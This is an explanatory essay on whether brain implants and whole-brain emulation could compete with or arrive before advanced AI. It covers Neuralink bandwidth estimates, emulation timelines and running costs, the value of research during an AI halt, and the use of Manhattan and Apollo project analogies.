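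Neuralink's engineers built the link to Grok the same month, during 72 hours at a participant's home. When the participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" and describes a task, Grok takes control of the computer. According to Губайловский, the engineers also trained the system to detect when the participant is trying to speak and fed the synthetic voice into phone calls. Grok lets a paralysed person get much more done with a few words, as it would for anyone who typed the same request.

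Better software may bring further gains from the same electrodes. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink trains its decoders on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. In one experiment, engineers changed only 1 per cent of the parameters in a model trained on one person, and it worked better for a second person than the decoder that person had been using.

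Other implants use electrodes that lie on the brain's surface instead of piercing it. These pick up the combined activity of many neurons, which is less detailed but can be very stable. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a man with ALS who used surface electrodes to give six spoken commands for three months without recalibrating the system. Another patient used an implant independently at home for about seven years. Surface electrodes have also produced 78 words a minute, though with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Merge Labs' proposed combination of ultrasound and gene therapy might reach far more neurons than these devices, but it is at a much earlier stage.

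No brain implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. Implant trials enrol patients, mostly to restore speech, movement or control of a computer, and don't test whether anyone reasons better with the device than before their illness.

### Whether bandwidth limits thought

Musk expects enhancement to come from a faster connection. On 30 October 2026, he predicted that Neuralink's output would "vastly exceed" the fastest speech or typing within a few years. In his 2024 interview with Fridman, he forecast 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

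Neuralink's speech result gives a sense of how far away that is:

- At six characters a word, counting the space, 75 words a minute is 450 characters a minute, or 7.5 a second.
- English carries about 1.2 bits a character. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the figure would be 4.7, but readers can often guess what comes next.
- 7.5 × 1.2 = 9 bits a second.

*Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* says estimates for English normally range from 1.0 to 1.5 bits a letter, so the true rate is probably between 7.5 and 11 bits a second before allowing for errors. By the same arithmetic, a million bits a second would be about 139,000 words a second, the length of a long novel.

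Zheng and Meister (2024) make the case against Musk's forecast in *The unbearable slowness of being*. They estimate that human behaviour of all kinds runs at about 10 bits a second. Their measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard. Someone typing 120 words a minute hits about ten keys a second, at roughly one bit each. Solving a Rubik's cube and memorising digits give similar figures.

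The senses take in far more. In one calculation, explained in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, each of the six million cones in an eye, the cells that detect colour, produces about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this heavily. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the output of the retina's million nerve fibres at about 10 million bits a second.

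The table compares these figures with typical smartphone typing and conversation speeds from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, converted at 1.2 bits per character.

| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 4 |
| Speech implant in daily use (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 7 |
| Neuralink's speech participant | 75 | 9 |
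| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 19 |
| Human behaviour in general (Zheng and Meister) | – | About 10 |
| Nerve from one eye to the brain | – | About 10 million |
| Cones in one eye | – | About 1.6 billion |

The figure for conversation depends on how much the listener can predict. A comparison of 17 languages found that they all transmit about 39 bits a second, because speakers of faster languages pack less into each syllable. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to account for the preceding words and got only 13 bits a second for conversational English. Zheng and Meister's 10 is therefore best read as a rough scale, not a precise ceiling. Every estimate for speech is within a factor of four of that figure, while Musk's million is far higher.

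If they are right, extra electrodes will make an implant more accurate but won't make its user think faster. They half-jokingly suggest that a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might communicate at about the speed of a phone call. According to Scientific American, they call the feeling that the mind holds endless simultaneous thoughts "the Musk illusion".

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Matt Angle, who heads the implant company Paradromics, makes a similar point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* and estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits a second. This is a good reason to build faster implants for people who need to control a robotic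 arm or their own paralysed limbs, but it gives little support to the idea that a faster link would improve someone's reasoning.

Paradromics has also reported more than 200 bits a second from its implant, based on playing sequences of tones to sheep and decoding them from the animals' brain activity. This rate shows how much information the device can carry. It doesn't measure how fast an animal or a person can make choices, because the experimenters chose the tones.

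### Bostrom's and Shulman's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that a brain could use a faster connection, partly because the retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a visual cortex that specialises in making sense of them. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in only about 30 bits a second, roughly one 300,000th of what the optic nerve carries. The eyes could deliver the text much faster, but the reader needs time to understand it.

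Bostrom illustrates the risks of surgery with a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Those implants' electrodes are larger than Neuralink's threads and stimulate deeper structures, so newer devices may be safer.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, made two further objections in a 2023 comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a post urging people to enhance themselves before they lose control of AI. He thought the bottleneck was how fast people think, since an advanced AI that wanted to help would understand ordinary speech very well. He also argued that much of the difference in ability between people arises during early brain development, so an implant in an adult would come too late to change what matters most. Shulman saw more promise in mind reading, which could,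 for example, let American and Chinese leaders check whether the other side was telling the truth about an AI treaty.

The evidence on adult brains is mixed. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler and colleagues (2014) trained monkeys to move a cursor through an implant, then changed how the monkeys' neural activity controlled it. The monkeys adapted within hours if they could use familiar combinations of activity, but struggled if the task required new ones. Oby and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys could learn new combinations over several days of practice. Adult brains are therefore more flexible than Shulman's objection might suggest, though learning a new way to steer a cursor is a small change compared with becoming more intelligent.

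Supporters of implants have a better reply on bandwidth. Bostrom's argument about the eye concerns input, but human output has only about a millionth of that bandwidth. Zheng and Meister's figures come from people using their mouths and hands, so the brain might produce plans or ideas faster than those figures suggest. Card's participant offers a small hint that the body can limit output. He went from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds and only mouthed the words. But he was still much slower than a healthy speaker, and his implant reads commands meant for the speech muscles, so it could hardly run much faster than speech.

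Jiang doubts that a much faster stream exists, partly because of how brains evolved. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have nearly the same timing, perhaps because brains must keep pace with muscles that work in much the same way in every species. Even if a decoder could reach further into the mind, it would pick up words the person had considered and rejected, so the person would have to take time to confirm what they meant. These are reasons to expect diminishing returns, but Jiang accepts that the speed of any hidden stream is still an empirical question.

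The best reply is that an implant could reduce delay even if it didn't increase bandwidth. Suppose a chess player thinks of a move and spends a few seconds entering it into a computer to see whether it loses a piece. An implant that detected the move and returned a warning within milliseconds would let the player discard bad ideas almost as they occurred. The warning could be a single bit, such as a tingle in one finger, which existing stimulation methods can produce. Over hundreds of short exchanges, the time saved could be large even if the player still made decisions at 10 bits a second. Chess programs no longer benefit from human help, however, so an implant of this kind would be most useful in work where people still have ideas that the AI lacks.

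### An experiment to settle it

Settling the dispute over bandwidth would require volunteers who can speak and type normally, because an implant may help a paralysed person only by replacing abilities they have lost. Epilepsy patients who already have implanted electrodes would be the obvious candidates. Researchers could show them a rapid series of questions, each with 16 equally likely answers, so that every correct answer conveyed 4 bits and a language model could not predict it. The volunteers would answer by voice, by keyboard and through the implant, with equal practice at each.

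The electrodes would have to cover areas involved in choosing an answer as well as the motor cortex, or the implant would only measure how fast the brain can send commands to muscles. The researchers would then repeat the test with the software ignoring some of the electrodes. If extra electrodes stopped raising the rate once the implant was about as fast as the volunteer's best speech, even though the decoder made almost no mistakes, thought would be the limit. If the rate kept climbing to 100 bits a second, the volunteers would be making 25 correct decisions every second, which would mean that Zheng and Meister's limit comes from speech and movement rather than thought.

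A faster link might still not make anyone more intelligent. To test this, the same volunteers should also work with an AI model on hard, unfamiliar problems, using the implant for some and a keyboard or voice for others. The AI should also attempt the problems alone. Musk's case holds only if the volunteers solve more problems with the implant than with a keyboard or voice, and more than the AI solves alone.

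## Whether the brain routes can arrive in time or compete with AI

People who expect de novo AI to decide the outcome can accept most of what supporters of the brain routes claim, including that a human emulation is possible and would be as trustworthy as the person it came from. If superhuman AI arrives twenty years before the emulation, the AI or its owners will have reshaped the world long before anyone switches the emulation on. If the emulation arrives soon after the AI, it will have to compete with machines that do the same work for a tiny fraction of the price. Implants may come sooner, but a person with one might add little to what the connected AI can do alone.

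This argument depends on dates and prices, and AI's progress in 2026 has strengthened it. In November, Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. AI also speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

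### Forecasts for AI and for emulation

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to revise the forecasts of their group, the AI Futures Project. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. AI meets their standard if a company would rather rely on AIs alone than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

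The group has changed its forecast several times. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had just moved its date for superintelligence back to 2034. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates only slightly earlier. Even the boldest version of the August model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that METR's figures imply for November. The model was evidently missing something, and the new forecast relies heavily on a single report.

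Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

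*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports some later dates. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in the survey a year before. The surveyed researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, partly because that also requires businesses to adopt the machines. They answered before nearly all of the progress described above.

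Forecasts for emulation begin roughly where these end. In the Asimov Press article, Schons guesses that an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval fish could take three to eight years. If that works, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human forecast is also for a generic brain pieced together from many individuals' data, while the safety argument for emulation depends on copying one trusted person.

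Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, produced a distribution of dates by running 100,000 random scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three ingredients does:

- **Hardware.** The model picks a level of biological detail and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then finds the year in which that budget buys enough computing power.
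- **Scanning.** Serious research starts at some point within 30 years and typically takes about a decade.
- **Neuroscience.** Work on turning scans into running models starts at the same time, but its length varies much more.

If emulation ever arrives, the model gives it a 50 per cent chance of doing so before 2064 and only a 2.4 per cent chance before 2040. Sandberg admitted that the result mostly combines his own guesses, and thought nobody could estimate how long the neuroscience would take. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the scenarios. That now looks too pessimistic about hardware, because a supercomputer costing roughly $600 million may already be able to hold a fairly detailed brain model. But nobody has yet started scanning on the industrial scale that the model assumes. When Sandberg used an older set of hardware data, the median moved only to 2059.

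*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts when the first digital mind, a computer system with subjective experience, would exist. If emulations are conscious, they would count as digital minds, so the experts' estimates set a rough upper limit on the chance of emulation by a given date. Most respondents expected the first digital mind to be an AI trained by machine learning, and 89 per cent thought digital minds unlikely to arrive before human-level AI. The sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously.

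| Forecast | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| 2023 survey in Sarma and colleagues | Machines better than humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Caviola and Saad | Any conscious computer system | 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 |
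| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | Median 2064, with half the scenarios between 2053 and 2080 |

Emulation has a serious chance of coming first only if the slowest forecasts for AI and the fastest for emulation are both right. Under Erdil's median forecast for AI and Sandberg's model for emulation, the chance of a human emulation before 2040 is still only 2.4 per cent. AI would still come first if the AI Futures Project's forecast were a decade too early.

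### How long emulation would take after advanced AI

AI might speed up brain science enough for emulation to follow soon afterwards, though Schons doubts that it would help as much as people hope, because emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many consist of handling tissue. If a 20-year programme were half analysis and half laboratory work, an AI that did all the analysis instantly would still leave ten years of laboratory work.

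*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo by a forum user called djbinder, assumes much more help. It imagines a superintelligent AI that designs the experiments and traces the neurons almost for free, with about $10 billion to spend on equipment so that thousands of machines can work side by side. Three steps would remain, mostly one after another:

1. **Working out how neurons change (3 to 12 months).** Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. At best, one batch would supply the rules and a second would test them.
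2. **Testing the method on mice (2 to 4 months).** The project would scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a living mouse's. Each failure would cost weeks or months.
3. **Scanning the human brain (2 to 4 months).** The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however many machines are available.

These ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. In the text, djbinder gives about six months as a very optimistic estimate and says the work could easily take more than a year. Skipping the mouse would save time, but a scan destroys the brain, so the project could not rescan it after finding that it had failed to record an important protein.

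A superintelligence might invent a much faster way to scan, but djbinder doubts it because a scan must capture so much information. At roughly 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, a human wiring map holds about 2 petabytes. Much of this records one person's experience, so nobody could work it out from that person's genes or from other brains. Existing methods of scanning living brains are far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep, and no known signal could carry petabytes out of a living brain without damaging it. This is a good reason to expect slow scanning, although djbinder admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives.

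The schedule looks optimistic in other ways. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 fast microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist, and factories now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The project would also have to check that the emulation did not slowly drift from the original person. Observing one year of the emulation's experience would take two and a half months at five times human speed.

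If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI may go from replacing AI researchers to beating top experts at nearly everything in less than a year.

### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

Once an emulation existed, someone would have to pay to run it. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100 chips, which it prices at $2 an hour each:

- 20,000 × $2 = $40,000 for each hour that the emulation runs.
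- At human speed, an hour of its work costs the full $40,000.
- At five times human speed, it does five hours of work in that time, so each costs $8,000.
- A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour. The emulation is therefore 40 to 200 times as expensive.

The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips widens the cost estimate to between $4,000 and $80,000 per hour of work, or 20 to 400 times the cost of a person.

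AI is cheaper still, since a leading model can write a 2,000-word memo for 3 to 9 cents. An emulation running at human speed that took three hours to write the memo would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. This comparison assumes that the two memos are equally good, and an emulation of a brilliant person might write a better one. But the 20,000 chips running the emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so the emulation would have to be as valuable as all those copies to justify using the chips.

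Chips were also scarce when djbinder made these estimates. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together they could run 2,000 emulations, and 1 per cent of that capacity could run 20.

The price might still be acceptable for work that requires a particular trusted person. Running 20 emulations non-stop for a year would cost about $7 billion. At five times human speed, they would do as much work as 438 people working 2,000 hours each. Governments or AI companies could afford that if it made superhuman AI safe. But 438 living researchers at $200 an hour would cost only $175 million, so the emulations would have to be much better or more trustworthy than anyone the project could hire.

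Cheaper hardware would eventually close the gap with human wages. If the cost of running an emulation halved every two years, it would match that of the $200 professional in about 11 to 15 years, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. Compared with people, then, cost is a strong objection to an emulation in 2028 but a weak one to an emulation in 2048. AI models would run on the same cheaper chips, so the cost gap between emulations and AI may not narrow.

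Emulations might also become cheaper through distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger model does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, is that matching the brain's abilities takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A detailed brain model needs hundreds of times more. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ of the simpler operations that neural networks use each second, so in the best case one chip at $2 an hour might replace 20,000 chips.

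Nobody knows whether a distilled copy would stay faithful for long. djbinder thinks engineers could probably distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but not how their beliefs and memories would develop over months. To learn that, the small network might need examples from the full emulation living through months or years. Each year of experience would cost about $70 million at five times human speed, and training might need many such years. The emulation may also be a conscious person, who would be living through those years only to produce training data.

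Distillation also weakens the reason for wanting an emulation. A network that has only learned to match an emulation's behaviour is a simulation, and might act unlike the person in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers could reduce this risk by also making the small network match the activity inside each brain region, though this would probably save less computing power. Even a faithful distilled copy would inherit the design of a brain that evolved to run a body on limited energy, while AI developers can design for the task alone.

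### If governments halt AI development

A halt to AI development would remove the main competitor and give the brain routes time. djbinder considers such a halt the only plausible way for emulation to matter during the transition to superhuman AI, and proposes a formula for the value of early research in that case.

Suppose emulation takes T months from the start of the halt, and the halt has the same small chance, h, of collapsing each month. Research done beforehand makes emulation arrive Δ months sooner. The research affects whether emulation arrives before the halt ends only if the halt would collapse between months T − Δ and T.

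- The chance that the halt survives for T months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718.
- The chance that it collapses in a period of Δ months is about hΔ, if Δ is small.
- The value of the research is the chance of both: V = hΔ × e^(−hT).
- As h increases, V changes at the rate Δ × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT). This is zero when h = 1/T, so V is greatest when the halt lasts T months on average.
- Putting h = 1/T into the formula gives a maximum of V = Δ/(eT).

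The memo uses T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, for which the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent. So $100 million of research before the halt would raise the chance of getting emulations in time by less than one percentage point, even if the halt lasted exactly as long as would suit it best. Other lengths give less:

| Average length of the halt | Value of arriving 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|
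| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, djbinder uses 0.3 per cent and multiplies it by three more guesses: a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10 per cent chance that a halt would then be politically possible, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. The product is a three-in-a-million reduction in risk. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, spending $100 million would save an average of 24,000 lives. djbinder still considers this probably not cost-effective, but suggests that a first $10 million might be worth spending.

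Every input is a guess, and the answer is proportional to most of them. If the two 10 per cent chances were 30 per cent each, the result would be nine times as large. Some prominent people now want a halt. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and thezvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The estimate also assumes that a halt is equally likely to collapse in any month, which is doubtful. A halt might be most fragile at first, or become more fragile as computers get cheaper and secret projects get easier.

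The most important guess is Δ, the time that early research saves. If advanced AI is five years away, djbinder thinks everything the field does before then will save only one month, because the AI will redo most of the work better. A $100 million grant would pay for about 30 per cent of that work, so it would save 0.3 months. But a project that had already built a working mouse emulation, including the ability to learn, could skip much of the first two steps. If that cut the wait from 12 months to 6, the approximation would no longer hold, and the exact value, e^(−6h) − e^(−12h), is at most 25 per cent. The case for early research therefore depends on whether a project could get that far before advanced AI arrives, which looks unlikely on present forecasts for mouse emulation.

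The 12-month wait also assumes that the halt begins after AI can do most of the science, and that people are allowed to keep using it. Governments might halt AI sooner because such a system would be dangerous. Emulation would then depend on human researchers and weaker AI, and could take 20 years instead of one. Early research could save more time in that case. Taking five years off a 20-year wait would be worth about 10 per cent at best, but the halt would have to last about two decades. A later halt would need to last only about a year, but a very dangerous AI would already exist during that time.

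### The timing of neural integration

Patients can already use implants to give tasks to an AI, but the kind of neural integration that might make a healthy person much more intelligent is far off. The *Overview* of intelligence amplification guessed that it would take more than a million connections. According to Asimov Press, electrodes could record about five neurons at once in the 1980s, and implanted arrays now usually record up to 1,000. That is a 200-fold increase in about 40 years. At the same rate, reaching a million would take another 52 years.

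Companies with hundreds of millions of dollars may beat this trend, and the trend doesn't include newer methods. Researchers can already use microscopes to observe up to a million neurons at once in animals, but they have to cut into the brain and often restrict the animal's movement. Writing information into the brain is even harder than reading it.

Advanced AI could help neural integration by designing better electrodes and decoding their signals, but it could not determine in a month whether an implant is still safe after five years. An emulation project needs only one volunteer, so safety testing could delay widespread integration longer than tissue work delays emulation.

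For the same reason, early work on implants may keep more of its value. An AI could redo years of analysis in days, but it could not replace years of experience with patients. If integration would take five years after a halt began, and starting trials now would save one of them, the formula gives a maximum of 12/(2.718 × 60), or about 7 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for emulation. Those inputs are illustrative, and a trial of a device that soon became obsolete would save much less. A halt would also help people who want to merge to keep up with AI, because the AI would stop getting further ahead.

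Without a halt, implants compete with AI on different terms from emulations. An implant user does not need 20,000 chips, so the price is roughly that of a person plus an ordinary AI model. Implants can compete only if the person improves on what the AI would do alone. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 compares AIs working alone with people who have no AI, so people working with AI could still beat both for a while after it is reached. If AI then improves as fast as the group expects, that period will probably end before healthy people can get useful implants. If Erdil's median of 2040 is closer to the truth, the period could last another ten years or more, long enough for better implants to be of some use.

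## How the Manhattan and Apollo projects are invoked

If emulation would normally take until the 2040s or later, its supporters need a reason to think somebody could finish it much sooner. Some point to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Both were crash programmes, meaning large, centrally directed and generously funded efforts to reach one technical goal quickly. Advocates of de novo AI also cite them, while biologists often prefer the Human Genome Project.

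### The three projects in figures

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1990–2003 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion | About $3 billion |
| Cost in recent money | $30–50 billion | $309 billion | Perhaps $5–7 billion |
| Peak workforce | About 130,000 | About 433,000, including NASA's other work | Thousands, at some 20 main centres |
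| Highest share of US federal spending in a year | 1.0% | 2.2% | Well under 0.1% |
| Highest share of US GDP in a year | 0.4% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

The spending shares for the first two projects come from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, an analysis for the US Congress. For Apollo's cost, Stine uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The table uses the higher figure from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which includes ground facilities, salaries and overheads. The Planetary Society also adjusts for inflation with NASA's own price index for aerospace work, which has risen faster than prices in general.

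The atomic bomb cost less than the B-29 bomber, which cost about $3 billion according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the bomb project's peak workforce at 130,000. National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives a much larger number, well over 600,000, because it counts everyone who took part at any time. For Apollo, NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a peak of 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA and 10,000 in universities.

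The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, was much smaller than the Manhattan and Apollo projects, but biologists have a good reason to prefer it as an analogy. It produced a catalogue, as a connectome project would, and scientists are still working out what much of the catalogued DNA does.

### Buying speed

The simplest argument from these projects is that enough money can make a slow technology arrive quickly. One online call for an emulation programme raises the objection that the technology does not exist yet, and answers by asking whether the reader has heard of the Manhattan Project. Another writer, who was preparing a survey paper on uploading, compared emulation with the Moon landing as it looked in about 1962. The writer saw the remaining work as a matter of scaling up, but expected it to take much more than a decade.

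The most detailed appeal to the Manhattan Project is in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about Dalrymple's plan. The organiser estimated that the plan would cost about $500 billion over 15 years. One participant calculated that 600,000 microscopes, at one per square metre, would fill a floor about 780 by 780 metres, and remarked, "Very Manhattan Project vibe." Participants also estimated a workforce of 100,000 technicians, not far short of the Manhattan Project's peak, and suggested spreading them across 10 to 100 sites in several regions.

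The organiser then asked Dalrymple to imagine being General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, with $1 billion to commit in the first week. Dalrymple would have set up separate teams to try two rival ways of barcoding membrane proteins. Other teams would have built a synchrotron beamline for brains, grown organoids, designed robotic assembly lines for microscopes and finished uploading the worm. Some of the money would have gone to long shots, such as tiny implanted sensors that communicate by ultrasound. The Manhattan Project also paid for rival methods, enriching uranium in Tennessee and making plutonium in Washington state, because nobody was sure which would work well enough.

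Other supporters of whole-brain emulation or neural integration want fast progress but don't cite the Manhattan or Apollo projects. *Biological superintelligence* expresses the hope that AI weaker than a human will speed up the science. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's leaders want to gain time by stopping powerful AI.

Apollo gives some support to the idea that more money speeds up a project. Its spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and The Planetary Society thinks this early money helped engineers solve the hard problems on schedule. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion up to its first landing and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after Congress decided to fund it, while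 Artemis began in 2017 and has yet to land anyone.

Stine's study also covers US government spending on energy technology, whose results most observers regard as less successful than the bomb or the Moon landing. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government spent $118 billion on energy technology over 35 years, compared with $98 billion on Apollo (both in 2008 dollars). Between 1975 and 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year, which was also Apollo's average.

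### Directing science to one goal

Writers also use the comparison to show that a government can choose a scientific target and organise researchers to reach it. In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, was starting MICrONS, the programme that later produced the cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex. Scientific American covered it under the headline *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The headline puts the comparison in quotation marks, but nobody in the article uses the phrase. The article itself compares MICrONS with the Human Genome Project.

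People who ran the programme did use similar language. Jacob Vogelstein, who launched it, called it the neuroscience equivalent of a moonshot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the moonshot effort to finally figure out the brain*. The Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* quotes David Markowitz, who later managed the programme, on IARPA's "moonshot investment". However, he compared the importance of the results to that of the Human Genome Project.

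Apollo cost more than 2,000 times as much as MICrONS, so the resemblance has to lie in how the work was organised. IARPA set a target of mapping one cubic millimetre of cortex and paid three outside teams to pursue it for five years, each by its own method. Its other goal, to use the findings to improve machine learning, was much vaguer. The mathematician David Mumford admired the mapping but was more sceptical that the findings would carry over to artificial neural networks. Jeffrey Lichtman, whose laboratory took part, said that whatever came out would not be a failure, because nobody had ever really seen the brain in such detail. That attitude is sensible for exploration, but Apollo would have failed if its crew had been stranded on the Moon.

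### Racing a rival

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body to Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* in November 2024. The report's first recommendation is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The program would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts. It would also give supplies for AI a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US defence procurement system, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first.

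Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. A journalist who covers the AI industry replied that the commission was calling for a militarised race on flimsy evidence.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for racing to build AI. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one and had surrendered two months before the first American test. China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in atomic weapons, but the fear of losing a race is still poor evidence of a rival's progress.

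Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reply that Apollo is the better model. They think a secret, military project would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI. They cite nuclear power as a warning, since it lost public trust partly through its association with weapons, although by their count it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They also doubt that America would win a race that depends on building power stations and data centres, because China is very good at such projects. They expect AGI to be useful in so many fields that the advantage will go to whichever country applies it most widely.

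Their Apollo-style programme would teach people to use AI, fund civilian applications and neglected lines of research, work on safety, collect data, expand the electricity supply and conduct diplomacy with China. Many of these may be worth doing, but the programme isn't much like Apollo. NASA had one main goal and could tell when it had reached it. With seven goals, this programme looks more like the energy research that Stine contrasts with Apollo.

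Apollo was also less peaceful in spirit than Chessen and Martell suggest. The Planetary Society quotes President Kennedy asking in April 1961 for a space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win". Apollo did avoid the bomb project's secrecy, which is the stronger part of their argument.

### Keeping a secret

The Manhattan Project also serves as evidence that a very large group can keep dangerous research secret. Most of its workers did not know what they were making. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. Congress knew little more. Stine writes that the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions, and that congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank cheque in February 1944 while they remained "completely in the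 dark".

This precedent is weaker than it looks, even apart from the Soviet spies, because the project had to stay hidden for only about three years. President Truman announced the bomb on the day of the Hiroshima raid, and six days later officials released a report with general technical information. An emulation project might have to keep its partial results secret for decades. Chessen and Martell think it is already too late to keep de novo AI secret, because knowledge of the main techniques has been spreading around the world since 2017.

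### How much science was known at the start

The comparison is useful only if a new project shares the features that helped Manhattan and Apollo succeed. Fabius Maximus' *Could a new "Manhattan Project" produce radically new energy sources?* (2010) argues that both were engineering projects whose underlying science was already well developed.

The basic theory behind both the Manhattan and Apollo projects was known when they began, but engineers still had to find out how to put it into practice. When President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on the bomb in January 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for three years, but nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Apollo's engineers could calculate a path to the Moon from Newton's laws, but NASA's history describes the project as relying on fast-changing technology and rapidly growing scientific knowledge.

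Brain mapping is in a similar position. Researchers know what images they need and roughly how to get them, although nobody has worked at that scale. Running an emulation from the map is different, because nobody knows the rules by which synapses change over hours and days.

Similarly, in neural integration, engineers can decode attempted speech from the motor cortex but have no theory of what signal would give someone a new idea.

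De novo AI does surprisingly well on this condition. Its developers have no complete theory of intelligence either, but they have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Investors therefore have some idea of how much another billion dollars will improve performance, though nobody has found a comparable law for alignment.

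### Recognising success

It was easy to tell whether the Manhattan and Apollo projects had succeeded. Those who watched the July 1945 test in New Mexico could see that the bomb worked, and Apollo's goal was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home.

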